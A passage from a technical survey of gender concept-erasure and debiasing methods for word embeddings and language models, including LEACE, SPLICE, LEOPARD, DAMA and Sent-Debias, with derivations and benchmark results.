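| captain | (0, 0.28, 0.96) | (0, 0.62, 0.62) |

No probe of any kind can now separate the two groups, but the embeddings of "nurse" and "engineer" have also become identical. Real embeddings have hundreds of dimensions, so removing a few directions does less damage.

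On GloVe, 35 rounds of projection cut a linear classifier's accuracy from 100% to 49.3%. Removing ten learned directions left accuracy at 54.4%, whereas removing ten hand-picked ones, the differences between gendered pairs, left it at 80.7%. However, the final projection applies to every word, so "mother" loses gender information along with "nurse".

A small neural network still recovered gender with 85.0% accuracy after all 35 rounds, but a different nonlinear classifier, the type Gonen and Goldberg had used, did no better than chance on the same vectors. So if one nonlinear classifier fails to recover gender, that is weak evidence that the information is gone.

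### Smaller gaps between male and female biographies

*Null It Out* also applied the method to the occupation classifiers of *Bias in Bios*. The researchers trained each gender classifier on biographies from one randomly chosen occupation, since gender can be unreadable across the whole dataset and still readable among nurses. They summarised the true positive rate gaps with a root mean square, which stops gaps in opposite directions from cancelling:

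$$\text{Gap}_{\text{RMS}}=\sqrt{\frac{1}{28}\sum_{y}\text{Gap}_y^2}$$

| Input to the classifier | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Gap before | Gap after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word counts | 78.2% | 80.1% | 0.203 | 0.124 |
| fastText embeddings | 78.1% | 73.0% | 0.184 | 0.089 |
| BERT embeddings | 80.9% | 75.2% | 0.184 | 0.095 |

With fastText and BERT, the gap roughly halved, and accuracy fell by five to six points. For BERT this took 300 classifiers, which looks like a lot of directions to remove from a 768-dimensional embedding for one attribute.

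Thirty-five rounds of removal may well have been too many. On GloVe, *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* protected against linear classifiers as well as the 35 rounds did by removing only the difference between the two group averages. Its projection also disturbed the nearest neighbours of random words less. Most of the effects of the 35 rounds came after linear classifiers could no longer detect gender.

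### Why equal averages stop a linear probe

In *LEACE*, Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023) explained why removing one direction is enough. They proved that gender is completely erased for linear classifiers exactly when both groups have the same average vector, or equivalently, when gender has zero covariance with every coordinate of the embedding.

Let *X* be the embedding, and let *Z* be 1 for women and 0 for men. Let *p* be the share of women, $\mu_1$ and $\mu_0$ the average vectors of women and men, and $\mu$ the overall average. For coordinate *i*,

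$$\text{Cov}(X_i,Z)=E[X_iZ]-E[X_i]\,E[Z]=p\,(\mu_{1,i}-\mu_i)=p(1-p)(\mu_{1,i}-\mu_{0,i})$$

Both groups have members, so the covariance is zero if and only if the two averages agree in that coordinate.

Now suppose the averages agree in every coordinate. A linear probe computes $b+w\cdot X$ and pays a loss *L*, which is convex (it curves upwards) for logistic regression and most other standard methods. By Jensen's inequality, the average of a convex function is at least the function of the average. Applying this within each gender gives

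$$E\big[L(b+w\cdot X,\,Z)\big]\;\ge\;E\big[L(b+w\cdot\mu_Z,\,Z)\big]=E\big[L(b+w\cdot\mu,\,Z)\big]$$

On the right, everyone gets the same prediction, $b+w\cdot\mu$. Whatever its weights, the probe therefore does no better than the best constant guess.

To prove the converse, we can start logistic regression at the best constant guess, with all weights at zero. The gradient of its loss with respect to the weights is $-\text{Cov}(X,Z)$. If this covariance is nonzero, a small step in its direction lowers the loss, so the probe predicts gender better than the constant guess does.

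### The smallest change that does the job

Many edits make the averages equal. Least-squares concept erasure (LEACE) finds the one that moves the embeddings least, among all transformations of the form $r(x)=Ax+b$:

$$\min_{A,b}\;E\|r(X)-X\|^2\quad\text{subject to}\quad \text{Cov}(r(X),Z)=0$$

No training by trial and error is necessary, because the problem has an exact solution:

$$r(x)=x-W^{+}PW(x-\mu)$$

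The matrix *W* "whitens" the data by rescaling the space so that every direction has the same variance and no two are correlated. *P* picks out the part of the whitened vector that correlates with gender. $W^{+}$ reverses the whitening, and the formula subtracts the result from the original vector.

For two groups, the formula becomes simpler. Write $\delta=\mu_1-\mu_0$ for the difference between the averages, and Σ for the covariance matrix of the embedding, which must be invertible here:

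$$r(x)=x-\frac{\delta^\top\Sigma^{-1}(x-\mu)}{\delta^\top\Sigma^{-1}\delta}\;\delta$$

LEACE and the single projection of *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* both subtract a multiple of δ from each vector, but the amount differs. The single projection subtracts the vector's component along δ, while LEACE also accounts for correlations between coordinates.

Belrose and colleagues give an example with two coordinates, shown here with invented labels. The first coordinate is 1 for a medical biography and −1 for any other. The second is the first plus 1 if the biography is of a woman, and the first minus 1 if it is of a man.

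| Biography | Original | Second coordinate set to zero | LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Woman, medical | (1, 2) | (1, 0) | (1, 1) |
| Man, medical | (1, 0) | (1, 0) | (1, 1) |
| Woman, other | (−1, 0) | (−1, 0) | (−1, −1) |
| Man, other | (−1, −2) | (−1, 0) | (−1, −1) |

Both edits remove gender. Setting the second coordinate to zero changes the vectors by an average squared distance of 2, while LEACE changes them by only 1 because it keeps the part of the second coordinate that can be predicted from the first coordinate.

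"Least change" means the smallest average squared distance. The same edit is the smallest even if the coordinates are rescaled or rotated. It isn't necessarily the least harmful edit for a given task, since a small change could greatly affect how well surgeons can be told from physicians. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) describes a later variant, SPLINCE, that gives the same guarantee while preserving the covariance between the embedding and the task label.

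LEACE removed one direction from BERT embeddings of biographies, after which logistic regression predicted gender no better than chance. Occupation accuracy fell from 79.3% to 77.3%, and the root-mean-square gap fell from 0.198 to 0.084. But when Belrose and colleagues refitted the occupation classifier to the erased embeddings, accuracy rose to 78.1% and the gap rose to 0.158, which undid about two thirds of its earlier reduction.

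The theorem allows a true positive rate gap to remain because the gap compares men and women within an occupation. Men and women can have the same average vector over all biographies even when male and female surgeons have different averages. *Null It Out* trained its gender classifiers within occupations, which may be why it reached a smaller gap, although it also lost more accuracy.

### How a single coordinate can defeat linear erasure

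Suppose an embedding has one coordinate. Its values are 1 and −1 equally often in one group, and 3 and −3 equally often in the other. Both averages are zero, so the coordinate has zero covariance with group membership. Logistic regression therefore gives it a weight of 0 and can't use it to predict the group. But the absolute value is always 1 in the first group and 3 in the second, so a cut-off at 2 separates them perfectly. A neural network with two hidden units can compute the absolute value and so tell the groups apart.

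Even some linear rules can still partly separate the groups, because the guarantee covers average loss, not accuracy. Assigning every value above 2 to the second group classifies three of the four values correctly. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* notes a similar gap for ranking. If one group has the values −1, −1 and 2 and the other has only zeros, both averages are zero, but a random member of the second group outranks a random member of the first two times out of three.

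Real embeddings behave much like the one-coordinate example. In *Nonlinear Concept Erasure*, Saillenfest and Lemberger (2025) probed GloVe with scikit-learn's multilayer perceptrons, which are small neural networks. The probes recovered gender with 100% accuracy before LEACE and 96.3% after it. On BERT biographies, accuracy fell from 99.4% to 98.6%. In both cases, linear erasure removed almost none of the information these probes needed to recover gender.

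### From nonlinear probes to whole distributions

An obvious next step is to repeat nullspace projection with neural networks, as *Shielded Representations* does. If *f*(*x*) is the network's log-odds for one gender, the method moves each vector along the gradient of *f*:

$$x_{\text{new}}=x-\frac{f(x)}{\|\nabla f(x)\|^2}\,\nabla f(x)$$

For a linear classifier with no offset, this is exactly the earlier subtraction. For a neural network, it moves each vector roughly to the network's decision boundary. The method still handles only one network at a time, and another network may be able to predict gender from different information in the vectors.

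Several methods use a kernel, a similarity function that in effect adds many nonlinear coordinates, such as squares, to each vector. They then perform linear erasure in this enlarged space. Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti (2026) object in *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure* that this stops only linear probes in the enlarged space.

In an invented example, one group has the values 2 and −2, and the other has 1, −1, 3 and −3. Both groups have an average value of zero and an average absolute value of 2, so erasure that only equalizes these two averages would change nothing. A classifier could still separate the groups perfectly, because the absolute value is always 2 in the first and never 2 in the second.

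A guarantee against every probe requires the two groups to have the same distribution of vectors, not just the same averages. Saillenfest and Lemberger aim for this directly with a method called LEOPARD. It learns a projection onto a smaller number of dimensions, chosen so that the male and female distributions match there. Its measure of mismatch is the maximum mean discrepancy:

$$\text{MMD}^2=E[k(a,a')]+E[k(b,b')]-2E[k(a,b)],\qquad k(u,v)=e^{-\|u-v\|^2/2\sigma^2}$$

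Here *a* and *a′* are random members of one group, *b* and *b′* are random members of the other, and *k* is close to 1 for nearby vectors and close to 0 for distant ones. If the groups have the same distribution, members are as similar across groups as within them, so the discrepancy is zero. With this kernel, the discrepancy is zero only if the distributions are the same. The groups with values ±1 and ±3 have the same average, but with σ set to 1 their discrepancy is 0.57 + 0.50 − 0.14 = 0.93.

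The number of dimensions LEOPARD keeps is a setting. Keeping fewer removes more gender and more of everything else. It works best after LEACE has already equalised the averages. These are the results on GloVe, where chance is 50% and word similarity is the correlation with human ratings:

| Method | Gender recovered | Word similarity |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 0.70 |
| LEACE | 96.3% | 0.69 |
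| FaRM | 52.7% | 0.57 |
| KRaM | 53.7% | 0.58 |
| LEOPARD alone, 75 of 300 dimensions | 57.3% | 0.45 |
| LEACE then LEOPARD, 125 dimensions | 51.8% | 0.64 |

The earlier methods FaRM and KRaM train a neural network to spread out the vectors within each gender group, with KRaM using a kernel. After either method, classifiers predict gender at close to chance, but the vectors lose a good deal of meaning. LEACE followed by LEOPARD keeps more meaning, though the similarity test has only 196 word pairs, so a difference of a few hundredths in the score means little.

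Removing gender loses much more useful information on biographies. FaRM reduced gender recovery to 58.8%, where chance is 53.5%, but occupation accuracy fell from 80.0% to 55.6%. LEACE followed by LEOPARD, with 150 of 768 dimensions, resulted in 55.9% gender recovery and 65.5% occupation accuracy.

Near-chance scores also depend on how thoroughly researchers test for remaining gender information. Saillenfest and Lemberger trained their probes for at most 20 passes through the data. Akbari and colleagues tried several nonlinear probes and reported the most successful one. On *Bias in Bios*, that probe still scored 8 points above chance against the best earlier method they tested with ordinary BERT embeddings, and 14 points above chance with fine-tuned BERT.

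### A code that holds everything except gender

Obliviator, the method of Akbari and colleagues, trains a series of encoders to reduce the statistical dependence between the new vectors and gender, as measured by the Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC). With a suitable kernel, HSIC is zero only when the vectors and gender are independent. Other terms in the loss keep the new vectors related to the old ones and, where labels exist, to occupation.

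Obliviator reduced the accuracy of gender prediction to about chance in every setting. How much this reduced accuracy in predicting occupation depended on the language model. The drop was only mild with embeddings from DeepSeek, a much larger model than BERT, when occupation labels were available. Akbari and colleagues take this as a strong sign that the trade-off comes from how a model encodes gender and occupation together, rather than from an unavoidable link between them.

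Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham (2026), in *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering*, found a cheaper way to get there. Like Kaneko and Bollegala, they train an autoencoder, but their decoder *d* receives the gender label *c* as well as the code *e*(*x*):

$$\mathcal L=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\|x_i-d(e(x_i),c_i)\|^2+\lambda\,\text{HSIC}(e(X),C)$$

This resolves the conflict between reconstruction and removal in gender-preserving debiasing. Here the label supplies the gender, so the code can leave it out.

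This can work perfectly for the groups with values ±1 and ±3 if the code is the sign of the value. Positive and negative signs are equally common in each group, so the code doesn't reveal the group. The decoder can restore the exact value from the sign and the group.

Simai and colleagues proved that whenever reconstruction is perfect and the code is independent of gender, no probe can recover gender and the code keeps everything else:

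$$I(X;e(X))=H(X\mid C)$$

The left side is the information the code holds about the original vector, and the right side is all the information in that vector beyond gender. On BERT biographies, at a gender recovery of about 56%, the method kept occupation accuracy at about 74%, compared with 61% for Obliviator with occupation labels and 56% without them. With Llama embeddings, occupation accuracy was about 81%, but gender recovery was 63%, well above chance.

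The proof doesn't show that training will find such a code. Belrose and colleagues had conjectured that no practical method can stop every nonlinear probe without damaging the embedding, unless someone knows in detail how the data arose. In the worst case, an embedding could contain gender in an encrypted form that no feasible probe could detect.

The theorem also assumes that gender is independent of everything worth keeping, which is false for occupations. Most of the surgeons in De-Arteaga and colleagues' data are men, so a vector that identifies someone as a surgeon is also good evidence of their gender. Simai and colleagues acknowledge that in such cases it is impossible to erase gender completely and preserve everything else, although small departures from independence did little damage in their simulation.

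If the vectors were independent of gender, any classifier using them would label the same share of women and men as surgeons. If a larger share of the men were surgeons, it would have to miss some male surgeons or mislabel some women in other jobs. Independence therefore doesn't guarantee equal true positive rates. When Saillenfest and Lemberger reduced gender recovery to 54.1%, almost exactly chance, the root-mean-square gap in these rates between women and men was still 0.082, about half its original size.

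## Can erasure spare the gender information a task needs?

When gender and occupation are correlated, the direction that separates men from women also partly separates surgeons from nurses, so erasing that direction also removes some information about occupation.

In an invented example, ten biographies describe four male surgeons, one female surgeon, one male nurse and four female nurses. The first coordinate of each biography's embedding is 1 for surgeons and −1 for nurses, and the second is 1 for women and −1 for men.

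| Biography | Original | LEACE | SPLICE | Erasure within occupations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Male surgeon (4) | (1, −1) | (0.4, 0) | (0.625, −0.375) | (1, −0.6) |
| Female surgeon (1) | (1, 1) | (1.6, 0) | (2.5, −1.5) | (1, −0.6) |
| Male nurse (1) | (−1, −1) | (−1.6, 0) | (−2.5, 1.5) | (−1, 0.6) |
| Female nurse (4) | (−1, 1) | (−0.4, 0) | (−0.625, 0.375) | (−1, 0.6) |

LEACE, the linear eraser that changes the embeddings least, gives women and men the same average, (0, 0). But it moves the male surgeons and female nurses, eight of the ten people, much closer together. If the embeddings varied somewhat at random around these points, an occupation classifier would start to confuse the two groups. The covariance between the first coordinate and occupation falls from 1 to 0.64.

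*Erasing the Wrong Thing* measured this kind of damage on chest X-rays. The task was to detect a collapsed lung, and the attribute to erase was the presence of a chest tube, a common treatment for that condition. After erasure with LEACE, the chance that a linear classifier ranked a random positive case above a random negative one fell from 0.907 to 0.731, and 73% of the loss came from pairs of images that differed in whether a tube was present. For a small neural network, that chance fell by only 0.021, so most of the information about the lung was still there in a form that a linear classifier couldn't use.

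### SPLICE: erase one covariance, keep another

Holstege, Ravfogel and Wouters (2025), in *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal*, add a second constraint to the one LEACE uses. For an embedding *X*, a protected attribute *Z* and a task label *Y*, their method looks for a matrix *P* with

$$\text{Cov}(PX,Z)=0\qquad\text{and}\qquad\text{Cov}(PX,Y)=\text{Cov}(X,Y)$$

The second condition keeps the embedding's covariance with occupation unchanged. Of all the matrices that meet both conditions, SPLICE moves the embeddings least, and the paper's first theorem gives an exact formula for it. Holstege and colleagues renamed the method SPLINCE when they published it at the NeurIPS conference.

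The formula is easiest to follow with one attribute and one label. Let *W* be the whitening matrix from LEACE, and let *a* and *b* be the whitened covariances of the embedding with gender and with occupation:

$$a=W\,\text{Cov}(X,Z),\qquad b=W\,\text{Cov}(X,Y),\qquad c=a-\frac{a^\top b}{b^\top b}\,b$$

The vector *c* is the part of *a* at right angles to *b*. The edit is then

$$r(x)=x-\frac{c^\top W(x-\mu)}{c^\top a}\;W^{+}a$$

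Replacing *c* with *a* in SPLICE gives LEACE. Both methods therefore move each embedding along the line that joins the average man to the average woman, and differ only in how far they move it. In SPLICE, that distance depends on *c*, which has no component along *b*, so SPLICE preserves the covariance with occupation.

In the whitened space, LEACE is an orthogonal projection that moves each point straight down onto a surface, while SPLICE is oblique and moves it at a slant, which is a longer path. In the ten biographies, the average squared change is 1.36 for LEACE and about 2.13 for SPLICE.

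The theorem assumes that the whitened gender subspace and the whitened task subspace share only the zero vector. With one attribute and one label, this means *a* and *b* must not be parallel. If they are parallel, the conditions contradict each other because the method would have to both delete and keep the same direction. In that case *c* is zero, so the formula divides by zero. If *a* and *b* are nearly parallel, a solution exists but can stretch some embeddings greatly. If they are perpendicular, *c* equals *a* and SPLICE is the same as LEACE.

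### Refitting removes the advantage

The LEACE and SPLICE columns of the table contain the same information. Each SPLICE vector is the first LEACE coordinate, divided by 0.64 and multiplied by (1, −0.6). A linear classifier with a weight of 1 on the first LEACE coordinate therefore makes the same predictions as one with a weight of 0.64 on the first SPLICE coordinate.

The second theorem of Holstege and colleagues generalises this. If two projections erase the same subspace, linear classifiers refitted to each without regularisation (the usual penalty on large weights) make identical predictions. When $P_1$ and $P_2$ send the same vectors to zero, one linear map converts $P_1x$ to $P_2x$ and another converts it back. Any score $w\cdot P_1x$ therefore equals $w'\cdot P_2x$ for some weights $w'$. Both classifiers have the same set of possible scoring rules, so training finds the same best one.

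LEACE, SPLICE and plain subtraction of the difference between the group averages all erase the same single direction, so they are equivalent for a classifier retrained on the edited embeddings. SPLICE deletes no less information than LEACE does, which seriously limits any claim that a better projection can preserve information.

The choice of projection can still matter when nobody refits the classifier, because its weights were fitted to where the occupation signal was before the edit. It can also matter with regularisation, which makes a classifier rely less on a signal that the edit has shrunk. On *Bias in Bios*, Holstege and colleagues found that SPLICE preserved occupation prediction better than earlier erasers, most clearly when gender and occupation were strongly correlated. Their theorem implies that SPLICE's advantage over LEACE can't come from extra information in the vectors. On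 chest X-rays, *Erasing the Wrong Thing* found that SPLICE and LEACE differed by at most 0.009 with retrained linear classifiers.

### Erasing gender only within occupations

Neither method hides gender from someone who already knows the occupation. Among the surgeons in the table, the woman scores 1.6 after LEACE and the men score 0.4. Among the nurses, the women score −0.4 and the man scores −1.6. A gap within occupations is unavoidable because most of the women are nurses, which lowers their average, so the overall averages can match only if women score higher than men in at least one occupation.

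*Erasing the Wrong Thing* proves that giving two groups the same average embedding doesn't fully hide the attribute if it is correlated with the task and the average embedding still differs between task classes. A linear probe can then detect the attribute within at least one class. SPLICE has to leave the attribute detectable in this way because it keeps the task covariance by design. *Operational Abstractions of Neural Network Concepts via Topological Representations* (2026) found that low leakage across a whole dataset doesn't generally mean low leakage within each task class.

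*Erasing the Wrong Thing* instead changes the goal by introducing task-conditional LEACE, which equalises the average vectors for men and women within each task class but lets the classes differ. In the last column of the table, men and women in the same job have identical vectors. A probe can still predict gender correctly for eight people out of ten, but only from their occupation.

On the X-rays, this version kept the linear classifier's score at 0.865, compared with 0.731 for LEACE. The best probes, which were given the diagnosis, detected chest tubes about equally well after either edit (0.767 and 0.771, where 0.5 is chance), so neither edit protected against nonlinear probes.

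The same idea would suit the true positive rate gap, which compares men and women within an occupation. But the paper tested the method only on X-rays and photographs of faces, each with a yes-or-no task. *Bias in Bios* has 28 occupations, so the method might have to remove 28 directions and estimate some of them from very few people.

Avitan (2026), in *MANCE*, tries to limit the damage in another way, by restricting each edit to the region of the space that ordinary inputs occupy. A classifier's signals guide the edits, and the best version starts by applying a closed-form eraser. Avitan reports state-of-the-art results for nonlinear erasure.

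### Factual and stereotypical gender in Llama

The information worth keeping in a language model may itself be about gender. For example, the model should prefer "he" after "The king laughed because", but it has no good reason to prefer "he" after "The salesperson laughed because".

Limisiewicz, Mareček and Musil (2023), in *Debiasing Algorithm through Model Adaptation*, separated the two influences with a regression. They used ratings that Bolukbasi and colleagues had collected for each word: a factual score $x_f$ for gender in the word's meaning and a stereotypical score $x_s$, both running from −1 (female) to 1 (male). "Lifeguard" has a factual score of 0 and a stereotypical score of 0.6. They put each word into prompts like the ones above and fitted

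$$P(\text{he})-P(\text{she})=a_s x_s+a_f x_f+b_0$$

The coefficient $a_s$ measures how much stereotypes affect the pronoun, and $a_f$ measures how much the word's meaning does. A good edit would bring $a_s$ to zero and leave $a_f$ unchanged.

Holstege and colleagues used the same ratings, with the stereotypical score as the attribute to erase and the factual score as the label to protect. They reported odds factors. A factor of 3.98 means that raising a word's score by 1 multiplies the odds of "he" against "she" by 3.98, and a factor of 1 means that the score has no effect. They also made the two scores uncorrelated in the test data. These are their results for Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, which the paper calls Llama 3 8B:

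| Odds factor | Original | LEACE | SPLICE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stereotypical gender | 3.98 | 0.88 | 0.82 |
| Factual gender | 19.02 | 7.68 | 13.43 |

SPLICE and LEACE both nearly eliminated the influence of stereotypes and slightly overshot, so that male-stereotyped jobs now made "he" a little less likely. SPLICE kept 88% of the original effect of factual gender, compared with 69% for LEACE, measured on a logarithmic scale where the effects add up. This advantage is real here because Llama applies its old output weights to the edited vectors without refitting.

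On Llama 2 7B, though, SPLICE raised the factual factor from 15.71 to 24.27, so "king" and "queen" influenced the model's choice of pronoun more strongly than they had before. SPLICE keeps the covariance between the embedding and the factual score unchanged, but the model's predictions can still change because they also depend on how the original output weights act on the stretched vectors. The exaggeration seems harmless for pronouns after "king", but it means the gender information isn't preserved in the ordinary sense.

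On WinoBias, Holstege and colleagues again report that SPLICE did better than earlier erasers at removing gender without damaging the main task.

### Editing the weights

A permanent alternative is to build the projection into the model's weights. Limisiewicz and colleagues first looked for the parts of Meta's original LLaMA models that pass on stereotypes. They disrupted the prediction by adding noise to the profession word, then restored one component's original output at a time and checked how the pronoun probabilities changed. The feed-forward layers in the middle and upper part of the model, which transform each word's vector separately, carried the clearest stereotype signal with relatively little factual gender information.

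Their method, called DAMA, treats such a layer as a memory that maps a prompt to a pronoun. For each prompt, they recorded the vector going into the layer's output matrix and calculated which output vectors would make the model produce "he", "she" or "they". They then used partial least squares regression to find the directions that best link the two sets of vectors. DAMA multiplies the layer's output weights by a projection that removes these directions, so the edited model is no larger or slower.

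The edit reduced LLaMA 7B's stereotype coefficient from 0.235 to −0.005, but it also reduced the factual coefficient from 0.320 to 0.038. According to the fitted equation, after a word that is male by definition and has no stereotype attached, "he" was 39 percentage points more likely than "she" before the edit and 3 points more likely afterward. Both coefficients fell less in the larger models.

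In *Dual Debiasing*, Limisiewicz, Mareček and Musil (2025) replaced partial least squares with LEACE, which doesn't require choosing the number of directions in advance, and added a rule for preserving factual gender information. They collected 2,409 prompts about 219 stereotyped professions and 286 prompts about words such as "king" and "queen".

Limisiewicz and colleagues first prove that if stereotypical and factual gender occupy directions at right angles, erasing the first with LEACE leaves the second unchanged. The proof requires the directions to be at right angles after whitening, which is the easy case where SPLICE and LEACE coincide. They consider their assumptions unlikely to hold in a real model, so the method they use in practice does not have this guarantee. It splits the gender signal into separate dimensions and spares a dimension only if its link with stereotypes is below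 5% of its link with factual gender.

In Llama 2 13B, factual gender was concentrated in a few dimensions, while stereotypes were spread over many. In the first edited layer, the method erased 712 dimensions and kept 12. Across the twelve edited layers, it removed about 99% of the covariance with stereotypes and between 54% and 69% of the covariance with factual gender.

These are the regression coefficients before and after editing. "LEACE edit" is the same weight edit without the rule that spares factual gender.

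| Model | Stereotype: original | LEACE edit | Dual Debiasing | Factual: original | LEACE edit | Dual Debiasing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0.234 | 0.118 | 0.128 | 0.311 | 0.171 | 0.187 |
| Llama 2 13B | 0.244 | 0.098 | 0.119 | 0.322 | 0.159 | 0.206 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.262 | 0.084 | 0.140 | 0.333 | 0.157 | 0.209 |

Dual Debiasing kept 60% to 64% of the factual coefficient but also about half of the stereotypical one. On Llama 3 8B, the sparing rule raised the factual coefficient by a third and the stereotypical coefficient by two thirds, which is a poor tradeoff. On WinoBias, the edits with and without the rule narrowed the gap between stereotypical and anti-stereotypical sentences by about the same amount (from 36.8 points to 18.8 and 18.7 on Llama 3 8B).

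Half of the stereotype's influence survived even though the edit removed 99% of its covariance. Gender information probably still reaches the output through the rest of the model, since the edits cover only some of the feed-forward layers.

### Translating "the doctor"

In English, a writer can say "the doctor" without giving a gender. German requires a choice between "der Arzt" and "die Ärztin", and Czech also marks gender on past-tense verbs. A translation system has to use the gender information in the sentence ("the doctor finished her shift") and ignore stereotypes about doctors, so erasing all gender information would remove what it needs to choose the correct form.

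Limisiewicz and colleagues edited ALMA-R, a version of Llama 2 13B fine-tuned for translation, and tested it on WinoMT, which is similar to WinoBias but measures whether the translated profession has the right gender. The stereotype gap compares scores on stereotypical and anti-stereotypical sentences, and the male–female gap compares scores for men and women.

| Language and edit | Stereotype gap | Male–female gap | Translation quality |
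|---|---|---|---|
| German, original | 30.5 | 3.7 | 58.1 |
| German, LEACE edit | 20.5 | 10.0 | 55.4 |
| German, Dual Debiasing | 22.6 | 3.3 | 54.8 |
| Czech, original | 26.3 | 2.1 | 53.8 |
| Czech, LEACE edit | 21.6 | 17.7 | 50.1 |
| Czech, Dual Debiasing | 18.0 | 14.6 | 49.9 |

The quality score, chrF, measures how much the model's translation of ordinary text overlaps with a human translation. It dropped by three to four points in both languages, but translation into English barely changed.

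The LEACE edit reduced stereotyping but left the system much worse at translating references to women than references to men. Sparing factual gender solved this problem in German but helped only a little in Czech, where the male–female gap remained seven times its original size. Raising the threshold from 5% to 100%, which spares more factual gender, cut the Czech gap to 7.2. In German, the same change produced a gap of −10.1, about as large as the gap after the LEACE edit but in favour of women.

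The edits partly carried over between languages. Editing with German prompts alone lowered the Czech stereotype gap from 26.3 to 15.1, but it raised the Czech male–female gap from 2.1 to 21.6. The exact sizes are uncertain because the paper reports a German stereotype gap of 22.6 in one table and 14.4 in another after editing with German prompts.

Stereotypes also vary between languages, as Limisiewicz and colleagues point out. Women made up 36% of doctors in the United States in 2021 but over 70% in Lithuania, Latvia and Estonia. All the professions in Limisiewicz and colleagues' prompts come from the English list, so a Czech edit may remove associations that Czech speakers don't have and miss some that they do.

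### When every noun has a gender

In Spanish, "luna" (moon) is feminine and "sol" (sun) is masculine. Articles and adjectives agree with the noun, so a model's embeddings separate "luna" from "sol" much as they separate women from men. A method that treats all gender information as bias would damage the model's grammar.

*Estimating Grammatical Gender Directions in Contextual Embeddings under Controlled and Natural Contexts* tried to isolate the grammatical part in BERT-style models. The researchers gathered about 6,000 nouns for inanimate things in each of Spanish and French, half masculine and half feminine, and placed them in bland template sentences or in sentences from Wikipedia. The simplest of their three estimates of the grammatical direction is the average masculine noun minus the average feminine noun. They subtracted this direction from every embedding and measured two gaps along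 a separate direction for the gender of people:

$$R_{\text{noun}}=1-\frac{\text{noun gap after}}{\text{noun gap before}},\qquad P_{\text{occ}}=\frac{\text{occupation gap after}}{\text{occupation gap before}}$$

The occupation gap comes from 100 pairs in each language, such as "actor" and "actriz". Ideally, both scores would be 1: things would lose their apparent gender and people would keep theirs. (Another passage in the paper measures the gaps along the subtracted direction itself, which would always give zero.)

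The difference of averages removed 93% of the noun gap and kept 82% of the occupation gap, which fits the theory behind LEACE. A linear support vector machine, which finds the best boundary between the two groups, removed only 77% and kept 80%. Linear discriminant analysis removed 44% and kept 87%.

Results also varied by language and model. With template sentences, the Spanish model BETO kept 92% of the occupation gap, while the three French settings kept 76% to 78%. Template sentences removed more of the noun gap for every model, but Wikipedia sentences scored higher in three of the six settings on the paper's main score, which combines both goals. The paper still concludes that template sentences give the best direction.

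Removing grammatical gender therefore also removed about a fifth of the difference between words such as "actor" and "actriz". Some of that loss may be appropriate, since these words have grammatical gender too. The study also doesn't show whether the remaining difference reflects meaning or stereotype. It excluded occupations with a single form for both genders, such as the Spanish "dentista", where an association with men or women would be the clearest sign of a stereotype.

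## How are sentence embeddings and whole language models debiased, and what is lost?

Hard debiasing can edit a static embedding word by word, changing the vector for "nurse" and leaving the one for "mother" alone. But BERT has no fixed vector for "nurse" to correct. Its larger version has 24 layers and 340 million parameters, and Kaneko and Bollegala (2021), in *Debiasing Pre-trained Contextualised Embeddings*, point out that it isn't obvious which of them cause a particular word's bias. The same word can also be biased in one sentence and not in another.

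Some sentences should keep their gender, and *Towards Debiasing Sentence Representations* (Liang, Li and colleagues, 2020) gives "she gave birth to me" as an example. Such sentences can't all be listed in advance, as words can, because the number of possible sentences is unlimited. Retraining is also much slower for language models, since GloVe takes a few hours on one machine while models like BERT take weeks on hundreds of machines. Most methods therefore start from a finished model and edit the vectors it produces, train it a little further or override some of its internal values.

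### Sent-Debias: subtraction for sentences

Liang and colleagues kept the subtraction from hard debiasing but estimated the gender directions from whole sentences. They searched five collections of text, including Wikipedia articles, Reddit posts and dialogue from the sitcom *Friends*, for sentences containing words such as "he" or "woman". Swapping the gendered word produces a pair of sentences that differ only in gender. The model turns both into vectors, and principal component analysis finds the *k* main directions, $v_1$ to $v_k$. Sent-Debias then subtracts the components of any sentence vector *h* along these directions:

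$$\hat h=h-\sum_{j=1}^{k}(h\cdot v_j)\,v_j$$

The printed formula for finding the directions seems to contain a mistake. It centres male sentences on the male average and female sentences on the female average. Following it literally would remove the average difference between the genders before the analysis began, so the main directions would probably reflect topic or sentence length. The paper's algorithm listing has a different subscript, which fits centring each pair on its own midpoint.

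Liang and colleagues tested the method with the Sentence Encoder Association Test (SEAT), which applies WEAT to words placed in bland sentences such as "This is a man". The average absolute effect size over six gender tests fell from 0.354 to 0.256 for BERT. It fell only to 0.298 when the method estimated directions from bland templates, which supports using natural sentences. The method failed on one of the six tests, which measures how gendered words associate with careers and families. The score went from 0.108 to −0.437, a larger bias in the opposite direction.

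Sent-Debias also reduced accuracy somewhat. With the debiased vectors, a linear classifier's score fell from 92.7 to 89.1 at judging whether film reviews were positive, and from 57.6 to 55.4 at judging whether sentences were grammatical. Liang and colleagues also acknowledged that they subtract gender from every sentence, including "she gave birth to me". The method therefore does not preserve useful gender information.

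### Context-Debias: training the model to separate jobs from gender

Kaneko and Bollegala's method, known as Context-Debias, changes the model's parameters instead of its output vectors. It uses gendered words $V_a$, such as "she" and "man", and stereotypical words $V_t$, such as "doctor" and "nurse". The program collects news sentences that contain exactly one of these words. For layer *i*, it averages the vectors of each gendered word *a* over its sentences to get $v_i(a)$, then trains the model to reduce this loss:

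$$L_i=\sum_{t\in V_t}\;\sum_{x\in\Omega(t)}\;\sum_{a\in V_a}\big(v_i(a)^\top E_i(t,x)\big)^2$$

$\Omega(t)$ is the set of sentences containing the stereotypical word *t*, and $E_i(t,x)$ is that word's vector in sentence *x*. The loss is zero when every stereotypical word is at a right angle to every gendered word. A second loss, *R*, keeps the model close to the original on sentences that contain gendered words. For every word *w* in those sentences and every layer, it adds up the squared distance between the new vector and the original one, $E_i^{\text{pre}}$:

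$$R=\sum_{i,\,w,\,x}\big\|E_i^{\text{pre}}(w,x)-E_i(w,x)\big\|^2,\qquad L=0.2\,L_i+0.8\,R$$

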